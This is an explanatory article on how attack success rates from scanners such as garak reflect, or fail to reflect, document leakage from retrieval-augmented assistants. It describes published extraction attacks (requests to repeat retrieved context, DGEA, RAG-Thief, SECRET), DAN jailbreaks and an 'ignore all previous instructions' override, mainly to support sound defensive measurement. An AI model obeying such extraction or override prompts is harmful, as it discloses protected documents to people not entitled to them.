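# What a low attack success rate shows about data leakage in retrieval-augmented assistants

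## What does a probe suite measure in a retrieval-augmented assistant?

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that answers questions using passages fetched from a document store, called its knowledge base, when a question is asked. Companies and public bodies build such assistants so that staff or customers can ask about contracts, policies or case files in ordinary language, without anyone having to train a new model on those documents. The knowledge base often holds material that only some users may read, so the assistant may leak, which means disclosing protected content to someone not entitled to it.

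Owners commonly gauge this risk with a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends the assistant a set of hostile prompts called a probe suite. A detector, which may be a simple rule or another model, labels each response a success or a failure for the attacker. The scanner reports the share of successes as the attack success rate (ASR). The meaning of a figure such as 0.6% depends on how the assistant works and how the scanner counts.

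### From a question to an answer

Suppose an employee of an engineering firm asks the company's assistant how much parental leave she can take. Software has already cut every document in the firm's knowledge base into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model has then turned each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Embedding models are trained to give texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions.

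The employee's question goes through the same embedding model. A search program compares the question's vector *q* with the vectors *c* of the stored chunks, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The program keeps the *k* chunks with the highest cosines, where the developer chooses *k*. If the handbook's passage on parental leave scores 0.82, a letter about one colleague's leave and illness scores 0.79, and the canteen's opening hours score 0.10, then with *k* = 2 the program fetches the handbook passage and the letter. The cosine doesn't depend on who is asking, so to keep the letter from this employee the firm needs a separate permission check that removes chunks she may not open. Some assistants have this check, but others search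 the whole store through a single account that can read everything.

The assistant's software then joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved chunks and the question into one prompt, often with labels between the parts. The language model processes the prompt as a single sequence and generates its answer piece by piece, each piece conditioned on everything before it. An instruction not to reveal personal details is part of that sequence. It may make disclosure less likely, but it doesn't remove the letter from the model's input. Normally the employee gets her answer from the handbook and never learns that the letter was there. A hostile user might instead ask the assistant to repeat every passage above the question word for word.

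A document in the knowledge base leaks through a response only if the search fetches a chunk of it and the model then includes some of that chunk's content. A hostile prompt that fails at either step gets a harmless response, and someone who sees only the response often cannot tell at which step it failed.

### What makes a disclosure a leak

Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who receives it and what the owner allows that person to know, so nobody can identify a leak from the response alone. The text of the letter, for example, is a correct answer when a personnel officer asks for it. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *garak* that, for language models in general, there can be an attack only where someone has made known, in writing or otherwise, what the application's builder intends to permit.

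In the simplest kind of leak, the model copies sentences from the letter verbatim. A paraphrase, summary or translation reveals the same facts in other words. For example, "he is off until March for treatment" may share no phrase with the original. An assistant can also leak information without disclosing any of a document's text. If an employee asks whether the knowledge base holds a plan for redundancies at the Leeds office and the assistant answers yes, the employee learns that such a plan exists. Researchers call an attempt to learn this kind of fact membership inference.

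Disclosure to a user without permission can take any of these forms, and it needs no trick. The employee who asks about parental leave may get an answer that draws on her colleague's letter because the permission check was missing or wrong. Her prompt is harmless and the response is accurate and polite, but it is a leak because her account isn't allowed to read the letter. A tester who sends the same question from an administrator's account, which may read every file, gets the same response without a leak, so what the test measures depends partly on the account used.

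### One probe through a scanner

The paper by Derczynski and colleagues introduced garak, a free, well-documented scanner that Nvidia maintains. A tester can use it to test a bare language model or a complete assistant. To test a complete assistant, garak typically sends each prompt to a web address and reads the field of the reply that contains the assistant's text. It does not need a record of which chunks the assistant retrieved, and a detector that works on the text alone cannot determine which they were.

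In garak's reports, a "probe" is a plug-in that may hold hundreds of prompts with a common technique or goal. We call that a probe family here and use "probe" for a single test prompt.

A run goes through the families one at a time. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the family supplies a prompt and wraps it in a record called an attempt, the scanner sends the prompt to the target, and the target's responses go into the same record. The scanner collects several responses because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that is refused four times may work on the fifth try. The current default is five responses per prompt. Testers can lower it to save time, but garak's maintainers recommend at least two, since a single response can miss intermittent behaviour. The README of garak version 0.15.0 still gives the default as ten, so it is safer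 to count the responses in a run's log than to assume a number.

Whether the scanner sends all of a family's prompts depends on the family. A full default run can take 80,000 requests or more, so garak limits the load with a cap of 256 prompts per family. This "soft" cap applies to families that can scale their number of prompts, though not all of them comply. Lowering it makes the run faster but the results less accurate. garak's *sysprompt extraction* family, which tries to extract system prompts, combines system prompts from public datasets with attack templates. By default, it takes a subsample of 50 system prompts and then also follows the cap. The resulting rate therefore covers only some of the combinations that the scanner could have built.

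A detector scores each response between 0 and 1 for signs of one kind of failure. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the default rule counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, meaning the attack succeeded. Each family has a primary detector and may have others, which run only if the tester turns them on. Some detectors search for keywords and others are trained classifiers. Both kinds make mistakes, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines how the choice of evaluator changes the ASR that garak reports.

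Two detectors can produce different rates from the same responses even when neither makes a mistake, because they look for different things. garak's *Reading the results* describes a small run from 2023 in which the scanner tried to get GPT-2, an early language model, to produce profanity, and collected 20 responses. A keyword detector for insults that refer to animals passed all 20. Another, for insults that refer to mental disability, passed 17 of them, and the scanner printed a failure rate of 15%. This rate counts the model's failures, so it is the same measure as the ASR.

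The calculation behind such a figure, as garak's *Reporting* defines it for one family and one detector, is

ASR = responses that the detector scored as hits / responses that the detector could score

The ASR denominator excludes responses that can't be scored. If a detector finds 10 hits in 200 responses, the ASR is 5%. If 20 of the 200 can't be scored and the 10 hits remain, the ASR is 10/180, or 5.6%. ASR counts responses rather than prompts or attackers. garak also prints hit@*k*, the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* responses is a hit. A prompt that gets one hit in five responses has an ASR of 20% and a hit@5 of 100%.

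Other definitions of the ASR are looser. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as the percentage of attacks that make a model misclassify something or generate incorrect outputs. This definition suits attacks that fool an image classifier but fits leaks poorly, because the damaging response is usually the one that reproduces the document correctly. Anyone who reports an ASR for leakage has to replace "incorrect" with their own criterion, and the result depends on what that criterion counts as a leak.

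After a run, garak writes a full log of every prompt and response, a shorter hit log of only the successful attacks, and a summary page. Derczynski and colleagues argue that security testing for language models should aim for exploration and discovery rather than benchmarking. The hit log serves that aim because an engineer can read the outputs and look for the cause. The summary page grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). When it groups several results, it takes the lowest by default. A tester can choose the mean or median instead, but the maintainers advise against both because averages can hide bad results.

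So garak does not, by default, summarize a group of results as a single percentage for the whole suite, but such percentages are common. Reports from the scanner of 0din, another vendor, open with one overall ASR and then break it down by family, with the number of attempts for each. Anyone can also calculate an overall figure from garak's log by dividing total hits by total responses.

In garak, the leakreplay family tests whether a model will replay its training data, and the extraction family above tries to extract the system prompt. Neither of these leakage families tests whether an assistant will reveal the documents it has just retrieved. An owner worried about the knowledge base can write a new family to test for that. garak's *Writing a Probe* recommends varied prompts and treats thirty as a reasonable minimum, since the scanner reports a percentage for every family, however few prompts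 it contains.

### An invented test run

Suppose the engineering firm's tester connects a scanner to the assistant and runs a suite of 400 prompts five times each, producing 2,000 responses, all of which can be scored. The tester wrote 40 of the prompts to obtain retrieved documents. The other 360 come from the scanner's general stock and are meant to provoke other failures, such as offensive language, malware code or a role-play in which the model drops its instructions. The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real report.

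| Prompts | Number of prompts | Responses | Flagged | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking retrieved documents | 40 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All others | 360 | 1,800 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Whole suite | 400 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |

Only three prompts produced the ten flags in the top row. One succeeded in all five of its responses, another in four, and the third in one. The other 37 prompts meant to obtain documents produced no flags, so the group's hit@5 is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. The tester has room for one number in the summary to management and reports the bottom right cell, "attack success rate 0.6%".

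The number is arithmetically correct, but people usually want it as an estimate of something the test could not observe in full, which may be called the target rate. Defining a target rate requires stating what counts as success, which population of attacks the prompts are supposed to come from, and the conditions under which the assistant runs, including the account and the documents in its store. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as a measurement problem, distinguishes whether the attack success rates being compared estimate comparable quantities from whether each test measures its quantity accurately. If a summary gives only "0.6%", readers have to supply the definition of the target rate themselves.

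Different readers at the firm could fill it in quite differently. Roughly from the narrowest to the broadest, they might take the 0.6% to support any of these claims:

- The detector flagged 12 of the 2,000 responses in this run.
- The assistant leaked protected content in 12 of the 2,000 responses.
- If the tester sent the same 400 prompts again tomorrow, the detector would flag about 0.6% of the responses.
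- Of all the prompts that people might write to get at the firm's documents, about 0.6% would work.
- This assistant leaks less than another one whose scanner reported 2%.
- Someone who wants a particular document and keeps trying will probably not get it.
- The assistant will do as well next month, with a newer model and more files in its knowledge base.
- The firm's confidential documents are safe.

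## How do retrieved documents leak, and does the success rate show how much comes out?

In the invented run, three prompts produced all ten of the responses that the detector flagged for disclosing retrieved documents. The firm can't work out from the flags how many documents came out. The search is a fixed calculation, so a prompt sent five times normally fetches the same chunks each time. If the assistant fetches two chunks per question, as in the parental leave example, three prompts can fetch at most six different chunks, and all three may have fetched the same letter. Ten successes from ten different prompts could have disclosed up to twenty chunks, and the ASR for the prompts that seek documents would still be 5%.

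### Fetching and copying

A chunk leaks only if the search retrieves it and the model then copies it. Most published attacks therefore combine, in one message, words about a subject to steer the search and an instruction to repeat whatever is in the prompt. If the attacker chooses the subject badly, the model repeats passages that are uninteresting or that the attacker already has.

In *The Good and the Bad*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used about the simplest message of this kind, a request for advice on some topic followed by a request to repeat the context, on assistants with medical dialogues and company e-mails in their knowledge bases. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Zhenting Qi and colleagues (2024) attacked real products, the customised GPTs that people build on ChatGPT by adding their own instructions and files. They extracted stored text from 25 of them with no more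 than two queries, according to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Qi and colleagues also recovered 41% of the text of a book. The 25 successes established that the attack worked on deployed assistants, but finding out how much of a file it could recover required the separate measurement on the book.

### Trigger rate, coverage and leakage

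Later teams chose their own models, documents and numbers of queries, so their results were hard to compare. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran six published attacks under common conditions. It tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash, on four knowledge bases: 5,183 scientific documents (SciFact), 3,633 medical documents (NFCorpus), 57,638 financial documents (FiQA) and 577,401 e-mails from the energy company Enron. It also tested eight more models on the medical documents. Each document was a single chunk, the retriever passed five chunks to the model per query, and each attack used 200 queries. The main figures are averages over three versions of the assistant with different search components.

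With *k* chunks per query and *N* queries, an attack can fetch at most *kN* different chunks, which here makes 5 × 200 = 1,000. Zhang and colleagues measure three things, to which we give plainer names:

- trigger rate = queries whose response reproduces at least one fetched chunk / *N*
- retrieval coverage = different chunks fetched / *kN*
- cumulative leakage = different chunks reproduced / *kN*

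A response counts as reproducing a chunk if it contains more than half of the chunk's words in the same order, with gaps allowed (a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5). The trigger rate is the closest of these measures to an ASR, and an earlier paper called it that.

Now suppose that a successful query yields everything it fetched, and that success has nothing to do with which chunks the query fetched. Then an attack that succeeds on half its queries should leak about half of the different chunks it fetches, and in general

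cumulative leakage ≈ trigger rate × retrieval coverage

The table below applies this to four results for GPT-5.1. TGTB is the plain request used by Zeng and colleagues. DGEA computes strings of words whose vectors lie far from those of the chunks it has already extracted, and RAG-Thief writes new queries that continue the text it has obtained. Zhang and colleagues report the trigger rate, coverage and leakage, and the other columns are calculated from these.

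| Attack and knowledge base | Trigger rate | Coverage | Product | Measured leakage | Chunks leaked | New chunks per successful query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA, SciFact | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70 | 0.35 |
| TGTB, SciFact | 99.5% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 360 | 1.8 |
| RAG-Thief, SciFact | 13.0% | 33.7% | 4.4% | 9.9% | 99 | 3.8 |
| RAG-Thief, Enron | 4.0% | 57.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 33 | 4.1 |

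DGEA and TGTB have nearly the same success rate on SciFact, but TGTB extracted five times as many documents. DGEA succeeded on every query and kept fetching the same 70 documents. RAG-Thief extracted 99 documents, even though only 26 of its 200 queries succeeded. Ranking these last two attacks by success rate would put DGEA first, although it extracted fewer documents.

On the Enron e-mails, RAG-Thief's trigger rate of 4.0% means that eight of 200 queries succeeded. Eight responses with five chunks each can disclose at most 40 e-mails, and these disclosed about 33. In the best-copied e-mail of each successful response, an average of 96.4% of the text came out in unbroken runs of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A test report could therefore give a success rate of 4% for an attack that extracted about 30 largely complete e-mails.

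For RAG-Thief the product is too low, and on SciFact it is less than half the measured leakage. This is probably mostly because the attack fetched the same documents repeatedly. It fetched 337 different documents on SciFact. If every query fetched its full five, there were 1,000 fetches, or about three per document. A document with three chances to leak, at 13% each, leaks with probability 1 − 0.87³, or 34%. This gives about 115 leaked documents, much nearer to the measured 99 than the product's 44. So the product understates the loss when the trigger rate is low and the attack fetches the same documents many times.

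The product of trigger rate and coverage can also overestimate leakage, because a response counts as a success even if it reproduces only one of its five chunks. For example, the IKEA attack normally uses ordinary-looking questions, but Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to copy. Against DeepSeek-V3 on SciFact, this version has a trigger rate of 54.7% and a coverage of 14.7%. The product is 8.0%, but the measured leakage is 4.7%.

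To test how separate the two factors are, Zhang and colleagues combined the search part of each attack with the instruction of every other and ran the 36 combinations on SciFact with the model Qwen-3-8B. TGTB's search queries covered about 38% whichever instruction followed them, but the trigger rate ranged from 39.5% to 100%, and leakage from 18.8% to 37.9%. For most combinations, coverage multiplied by trigger rate came close to the measured leakage. The factors aren't completely separate, though. With the queries of GEN-PIDE, a version of Zhenting Qi's attack, coverage varied from 18.5% to 48.1% depending on the instruction, presumably because the embedding model processes the instruction along with the rest of the message.

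Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For one attack on the medical documents, the trigger rate stayed between 91.5% and 98.0%, while cumulative leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5%. They regard the effect as small, which is true of the trigger rate, but the largest leak was over 40% bigger than the smallest, a difference the success rate alone would hardly show.

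### The same assistant under other attacks, and other assistants under the same attack

Cumulative leakage in attacks on GPT-5.1 with the Enron e-mails ranged from 3.3% for RAG-Thief to 83.2% for PoR, which explores the knowledge base by keywords. With the same assistant and documents, a tester would have reported a success rate of 4.0% using RAG-Thief or 99.0% using PoR.

The order of the attacks also changes from one model to another. On the same e-mails, TGTB leaked 69.5% from GPT-5.1 and 0.1% from DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief leaked 3.3% from GPT-5.1 and 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3. A firm choosing between the two models would therefore take DeepSeek-V3 if it tested with TGTB and GPT-5.1 if it tested with RAG-Thief. RAG-Thief succeeded with 97.3% of its queries on DeepSeek-V3, where TGTB's trigger rate was 0.2%. That rate is lower than the 0.6% that the engineering firm's tester reported for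 the whole suite. Rewording also undid much of the effect of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The models differ mostly in how often they copy retrieved documents into their answers. TGTB's queries fetched between 83% and 88% of the possible maximum from the Enron store with each of the six models, but the trigger rate was 88.5% for Gemini-3-flash, 0.5% for Qwen-3-235B and 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3. A low trigger rate like this doesn't show that the search kept protected documents from the model. The documents were in the prompt nearly every time, and only the model's response to one particular wording kept them from the user.

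Zhang and colleagues also compared trigger rates with the models' scores on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more (correlation 0.578, *p* = 0.039), as one would expect, since an order to repeat the context is also an instruction. But the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the study covered few models, so a model's IFEval score is not a reliable way to predict how much it will leak.

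*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with older models. When the query explicitly ordered the model to copy, the two GPT-4o models reproduced more than the smaller open models Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Wording also mattered. A command that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions succeeded less often than a bare request to repeat the context, apparently because the more aggressive opening triggered the models' safety training. Detailed step-by-step instructions had the highest success rate.

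### Rewriters, rerankers and summarisers

Many assistants use further components between the question and the answer. A rewriter produces several variants of the user's question before the search, a reranker re-sorts the fetched chunks with a second model, and a summariser cuts the chunks down to the parts relevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues added these one after another to assistants built on six models, using three of the knowledge bases.

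They conclude that the rewriter raises coverage and so helps an attacker with poor queries. Their detailed results are more mixed. With Qwen-3-32B, coverage rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on the medical documents and from 84.0% to 89.1% on the financial ones, but fell from 82.6% to 79.0% on the scientific ones. Leakage on the financial documents rose from 8.0% to 12.3% with o4-mini but fell from 21.0% to 14.2% with DeepSeek-V3.

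The reranker made no statistically significant difference overall, but on the financial documents all six models leaked less with a reranker than without. For DeepSeek-V3, leakage fell from 32.7% to 21.0%. An owner therefore can't assume that the overall result holds for their own assistant.

The summariser had the clearest effect. Leakage fell in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and knowledge base, in one case (Gemma-3-27B on SciFact) from 20.2% to 0.9%. It rose in the other two, both on the medical documents, from 4.0% to 7.0% for Kimi-K2 and from 6.8% to 8.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The summariser also made most answers less faithful to the documents, as scored by another language model. For Gemma-3-27B on SciFact, the faithfulness score dropped from 86.4% to 41.4%.

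He et al. had a model summarise the retrieved medical dialogues before the assistant saw them, and the share of documents that their attack could extract nearly verbatim dropped from 45.5% to zero. That measure counts only copied wording, so the whole drop shouldn't be taken as protection. The extracted text still had a semantic similarity of 0.911 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same content. This score can't establish how many private details survived, because it doesn't count facts and two texts about the same illness will resemble each other anyway. But it is a good reason not to conclude from the zero that nothing leaked. The defence also made answers worse for ordinary users, according to a judge model that preferred the answers based on summaries in only 19.6% of comparisons.

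### Percentages of different totals

Cumulative leakage is closer than the trigger rate to a measure of how much leaked, but it is a percentage of the chunks that 200 queries could have fetched, so it is a poor guide to the share of the knowledge base that leaked. TGTB's 36.0% on SciFact is 360 documents, or about 7% of that knowledge base. The 33 Enron e-mails are less than 0.01% of the Enron knowledge base.

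He and colleagues divide by the size of the knowledge base instead. Their attack, SECRET, uses language models to improve both the wording of the instruction and the search queries. They tested it on knowledge bases of 1,000 documents, with ten documents retrieved per query, and measured the share extracted after 300 queries. From an assistant built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a system prompt that forbade disclosure, SECRET extracted 34.0% of the medical dialogues, or 340 documents, slightly fewer than TGTB took from SciFact. LeakDojo's method would divide those 340 documents by 3,000 possible fetches, giving 11%. He and colleagues also use a different criterion for success, counting a document only if the extracted text differs from it by no more than about a tenth of its characters. The shares of documents that the two assistants leaked differ by a factor of about five, although the reported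 rates of 36.0% and 34.0% are close.

He and colleagues also report how often the assistant refused outright. A high refusal rate limits leakage, but a low one shows little about how much leaks. Five attacks on DeepSeek-V3 without defences met no refusals, and they extracted between 16.1% and 48.7% of the documents. RAG-Thief also met no refusals from an undefended Claude 3.7 Sonnet but extracted nothing, so a model can evidently respond to the attacker without copying out the documents. The paper attributes the failure of earlier attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to refusal rates of nearly 100%, but its own table gives rates between 0% and 45.3%.

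Studies also define the success rate differently. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if a judge model finds the response informative and the search fetched at least one document from the set the attacker wants. When that set is the whole knowledge base, a normal helpful answer to a normal question meets both conditions. Their rate then measures how often the assistant gives an answer that draws on its documents, which is a much weaker condition than reproducing half a chunk. They therefore report separate figures for what the search fetched, how closely the response resembled it, and how much was both fetched and reproduced.

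Separate figures make some disagreements easier to understand. In this benchmark, DGEA has the best retrieval of six attacks, with distinct documents making up 60.9% of everything it fetched, averaged over four knowledge bases. In LeakDojo's main comparison, which uses assistants without defences, DGEA's coverage never rises above about 17%. The embedding model probably explains the difference. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA works well only when the attacker uses the same embedding model as the assistant, whereas attacks that write natural sentences lose little when the models differ. So a high or low result for DGEA may depend more on what the tester assumed the attacker knows than on the assistant's protection.

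How an owner stores documents also affects the count. Qi and colleagues compared whole documents, overlapping chunks of fixed length, and triplets, which are short statements that link two things, such as a patient and a diagnosis. Attacks obtained the least private information per retrieved token from the fixed-length chunks and much more from triplets, because a triplet contains little except the fact. Ten leaked triplets may therefore hold more private information than ten leaked chunks, even though the triplets are far shorter.

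### How much of it was sensitive

All these measures give the canteen's opening hours the same weight as the letter about a colleague's illness. The threshold for copying makes this worse. Suppose the letter has 200 words and the assistant replies that the colleague is "off until March for treatment". Even if those words all appear in the letter, the response reproduces less than 3% of it, so LeakDojo counts no leak. A response that copied the letterhead, the greeting and two paragraphs on holiday entitlement, but left out the illness, could count as a full leak.

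*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by counting the items of personal data leaked, such as telephone numbers and e-mail addresses. It reports that count alongside the success rate, which is the share of queries that leak at least one item. When the paper's own attack was tested on the Enron e-mails with Llama2-7B, 216 of 250 queries (86.4%) succeeded. They leaked 563 items, an average of about 2.6 per successful query. The success rate would have been the same if each of those queries had leaked one item or twenty.

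The paper also counts distinct leaked chunks separately from the total. On medical dialogues, TGTB leaked 650 chunks, but only 103 were distinct, so more than four fifths were repeats. These totals need some caution, since the paper reports 1,039 leaked chunks for another attack, more than the 750 that 250 queries could fetch at three chunks each.

Lyu and colleagues also ran their attack on Llama2 models of five sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models generally leaked more distinct chunks, but the number of personal items, which the attacker wanted, hardly changed. Counting items also gives a switchboard number the same weight as a patient's private number. For the engineering firm, the quickest way to find out what its 5% amounts to is to compare the ten flagged responses with the documents.

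## How does the choice of probes determine the overall rate?

The summary for the engineering firm's managers gave the overall rate of 0.6% but left out the 5% rate for prompts that seek documents. The gap comes from how many prompts of each type were in the test, which the tester chose before the assistant had answered any of them.

An overall ASR is a weighted average of the rates for the separate probe families. Suppose family *i* supplies *nᵢ* of the *N* responses that the detector could score, and its own success rate is *rᵢ*. The detector then flagged *nᵢrᵢ* responses in that family. Adding up the flags and dividing by *N* gives

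overall ASR = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *nᵢ* / *N*

In the invented run, the prompts that seek documents have a weight of 0.1 and the others have a combined weight of 0.9, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.11% ≈ 0.6%. The table varies these weights and keeps both rates fixed.

| Prompts seeking documents, out of 400 | Weight | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0.16% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.6% |
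| 200 | 50% | 2.6% |

The last total is sixteen times the first, even though the assistant is the same. The weights also depend on how often the tester sends each prompt. If the tester had sent the 40 document prompts ten times instead of five, to catch occasional leaks, the overall ASR would have risen to about 1.0%.

Because no rate is negative, a family's rate *rᵢ* can't exceed the overall ASR divided by the family's weight *wᵢ*. With an overall ASR of 0.6% and a weight of 10%, the rate for document prompts is at most 6%. With a weight of 1%, it could be as high as 60%, because all twelve flags might fall among the twenty responses to those prompts. If the weight is below 0.6%, the assistant could have leaked on every document prompt.

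### What a general suite contains

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak to test whether models trained to reason step by step are easier to attack than similar models without that training. They ran 35 of garak's plug-ins on three pairs of models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, and sampled each probe three times. Seventeen of the plug-ins were versions of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without rules.

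| Category | Plug-ins | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Overriding the model's instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial suffix (odd text added to a request) | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Tree of attacks (automated jailbreak writing) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
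| Published average | 35 | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| Average with equal weight per category | | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The reasoning models are three points safer by the published average but less safe by the last row, which is calculated from the category rates. The tree of attacks worked about twice as often on the reasoning models, but it is one of 35 plug-ins, so it changes an average over plug-ins by less than a point.

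The effect is larger for the DeepSeek pair. The published averages are 34.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39.1% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. With equal weights they become 46.7% and 38.2%. Krishna and colleagues think R1's average was probably lower because the suite had many DAN variants, on which R1 did fine, and few of the attacks that succeeded against it.

Equal weights are no more correct than the published ones. There are seventeen DAN plug-ins because users kept rewriting a popular jailbreak, so their number is a poor guide to how often an attacker would use DAN against a particular assistant. But there is no obvious reason for a single suffix attack to count as much as all seventeen.

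For someone worried about a knowledge base, the more important number is the share of probes that ask for retrieved documents, which was zero in this study. Krishna and colleagues say their categories test, among other things, whether an attacker can make a model disclose private data, but they tested models without a document store. The nearest category is malicious web scripts, which could carry data out of a user's browser. A firm that ran this suite on its own assistant could get the same attack success rate whether the assistant refused to reveal its files or recited them on request.

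garak's standard selection has a similar gap. Nvidia's *probe reference* lists the plug-ins alphabetically, and 77 of those from "ansiescape" to "tap" run by default. Fifteen of them try to make the model repeat a message hidden in an encoding such as Base64 or Morse code. Nine place instructions inside a text that the model has to process, such as a CV or a report, which resembles an attack through a planted document but does not aim at disclosure. Eight belong to the leakreplay family, which concerns training data, and none of the 77 asks for documents from a knowledge base.

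This is understandable in a general tool, whose developers can't know what a particular firm keeps in its files. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) describes garak's coverage as centred on jailbreaks from published research. The categories also differ in size for practical reasons. According to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), most have between one and five plug-ins. Nobody chose those sizes to match an engineering firm's risks, but they partly determine how much each category counts when the firm calculates a total.

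### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Which mix is right depends on what the number is for. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow a framework from the social sciences for making this explicit. They define the target rate, which an ASR is meant to estimate, by three things: a success criterion *s*, a distribution *D* over the goals an attacker may have, and the conditions *C* under which the attacker works. A rule for combining several attempts at one goal completes the definition. If *p*(*g*) is the chance of achieving goal *g* under those conditions, then

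target rate = Σ *D*(*g*) *p*(*g*)

This is again a weighted average, but each goal is weighted by how likely it is rather than by how many prompts the tester wrote for it. The two averages can differ widely even if the detector makes no mistakes and the tester collects unlimited responses.

Most of the paper is about jailbreaks, where a goal might be instructions for a phishing website. For leakage from the engineering firm's assistant, a definition could read:

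- **Success:** the response gives the user any fact from a document that the user's account may not open, in any wording or language, or confirms that such a document exists.
- **Goals:** facts that a curious employee might want, of which 80% are in personnel files, 15% in contracts and 5% in technical reports.
- **Conditions:** an ordinary employee account, the current assistant with its permission check, and the full knowledge base. The attacker knows colleagues' names but not the system prompt or the embedding model.
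- **Attempts:** one message and one response per goal. An attacker who may try fifty times has a different, usually higher, target rate.

The firm could reasonably make a different choice on every line. For instance, if it dropped the clause about confirming that a document exists, the target rate might fall even though the assistant hadn't changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying target rates are worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two survival rates would still cover different periods.

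Suppose another firm's assistant has an overall ASR of 2%. If half the prompts sought documents, and the other half succeeded at the same 0.11% rate as in the invented run, then about 3.9% of the document prompts succeeded. That is lower than the document-prompt rate for the assistant with an overall ASR of 0.6%.

The other condition, measurement validity, requires each test to measure its target rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a 2024 jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the prompts had "succeeded", depending on the model. But many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Counting answers to such prompts as successes made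 the models look less safe than they were.

The irrelevant prompts in the engineering firm's suite bias the result in the other direction. Someone who reads 0.6% as a leakage rate is counting 1,800 responses to requests for insults, malware and the like as failed attempts to get documents.

Using the same suite for every assistant wouldn't guarantee valid results. A question about redundancies at the Leeds office tests for a leak only if the knowledge base contains something about them. Two firms with different files may therefore need different prompts to estimate the same kind of target rate. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a tester needs one definition but separate procedures for English and French.

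### Why a probe failed

Every failed probe adds an unflagged response to the denominator regardless of why it failed, but the reason is important for judging whether documents are safe.

Most of the firm's 360 general prompts were unlikely to produce a recorded leak. A request for malware, for example, makes the search fetch the nearest chunks, as any question does, but it doesn't ask the model to repeat them. The detector then checks the response for malware, so it would probably miss a quote from a confidential file.

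A prompt meant to extract documents may also fail because no protected chunk reaches the model. If the permission check removed the chunks, the failure is good evidence of protection for that request. But if the tester asked about a subject on which the firm has no confidential files, the failure is no evidence of protection, and an attacker who knows a colleague's name may have more success.

Some probes fail even though the protected chunk reaches the model, because the response leaves it out. This usually happened with Qwen-3-235B and the Enron e-mails in one of the attacks run by Zhang and colleagues. Of the failed probes, only these test whether the model will withhold what it has been given.

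The firm can separate these cases if it logs what the search fetched before and after the permission check. Suppose the log shows that eight of the 40 document prompts put a protected chunk into the model's input, each time the tester sent them. These eight prompts produced 40 responses, including all ten flagged ones. The 5% then splits into two factors:

8/40 prompts that reached a protected chunk × 10/40 responses that disclosed it = 20% × 25% = 5%

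When a protected chunk was in the prompt, the assistant disclosed it 25% of the time. The overall rate of 0.6% is 10% × 20% × 25% = 0.5%, plus 0.1% from two flags unrelated to documents. If the eight prompts are typical of what a well-informed insider would write, that insider should expect a success rate much closer to 25% than to 0.6%.

### Rates by family and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to report each family separately. garak's summary page can group results by a standard list of risks, and Derczynski and colleagues designed it to put the plug-ins with the most successful attacks first.

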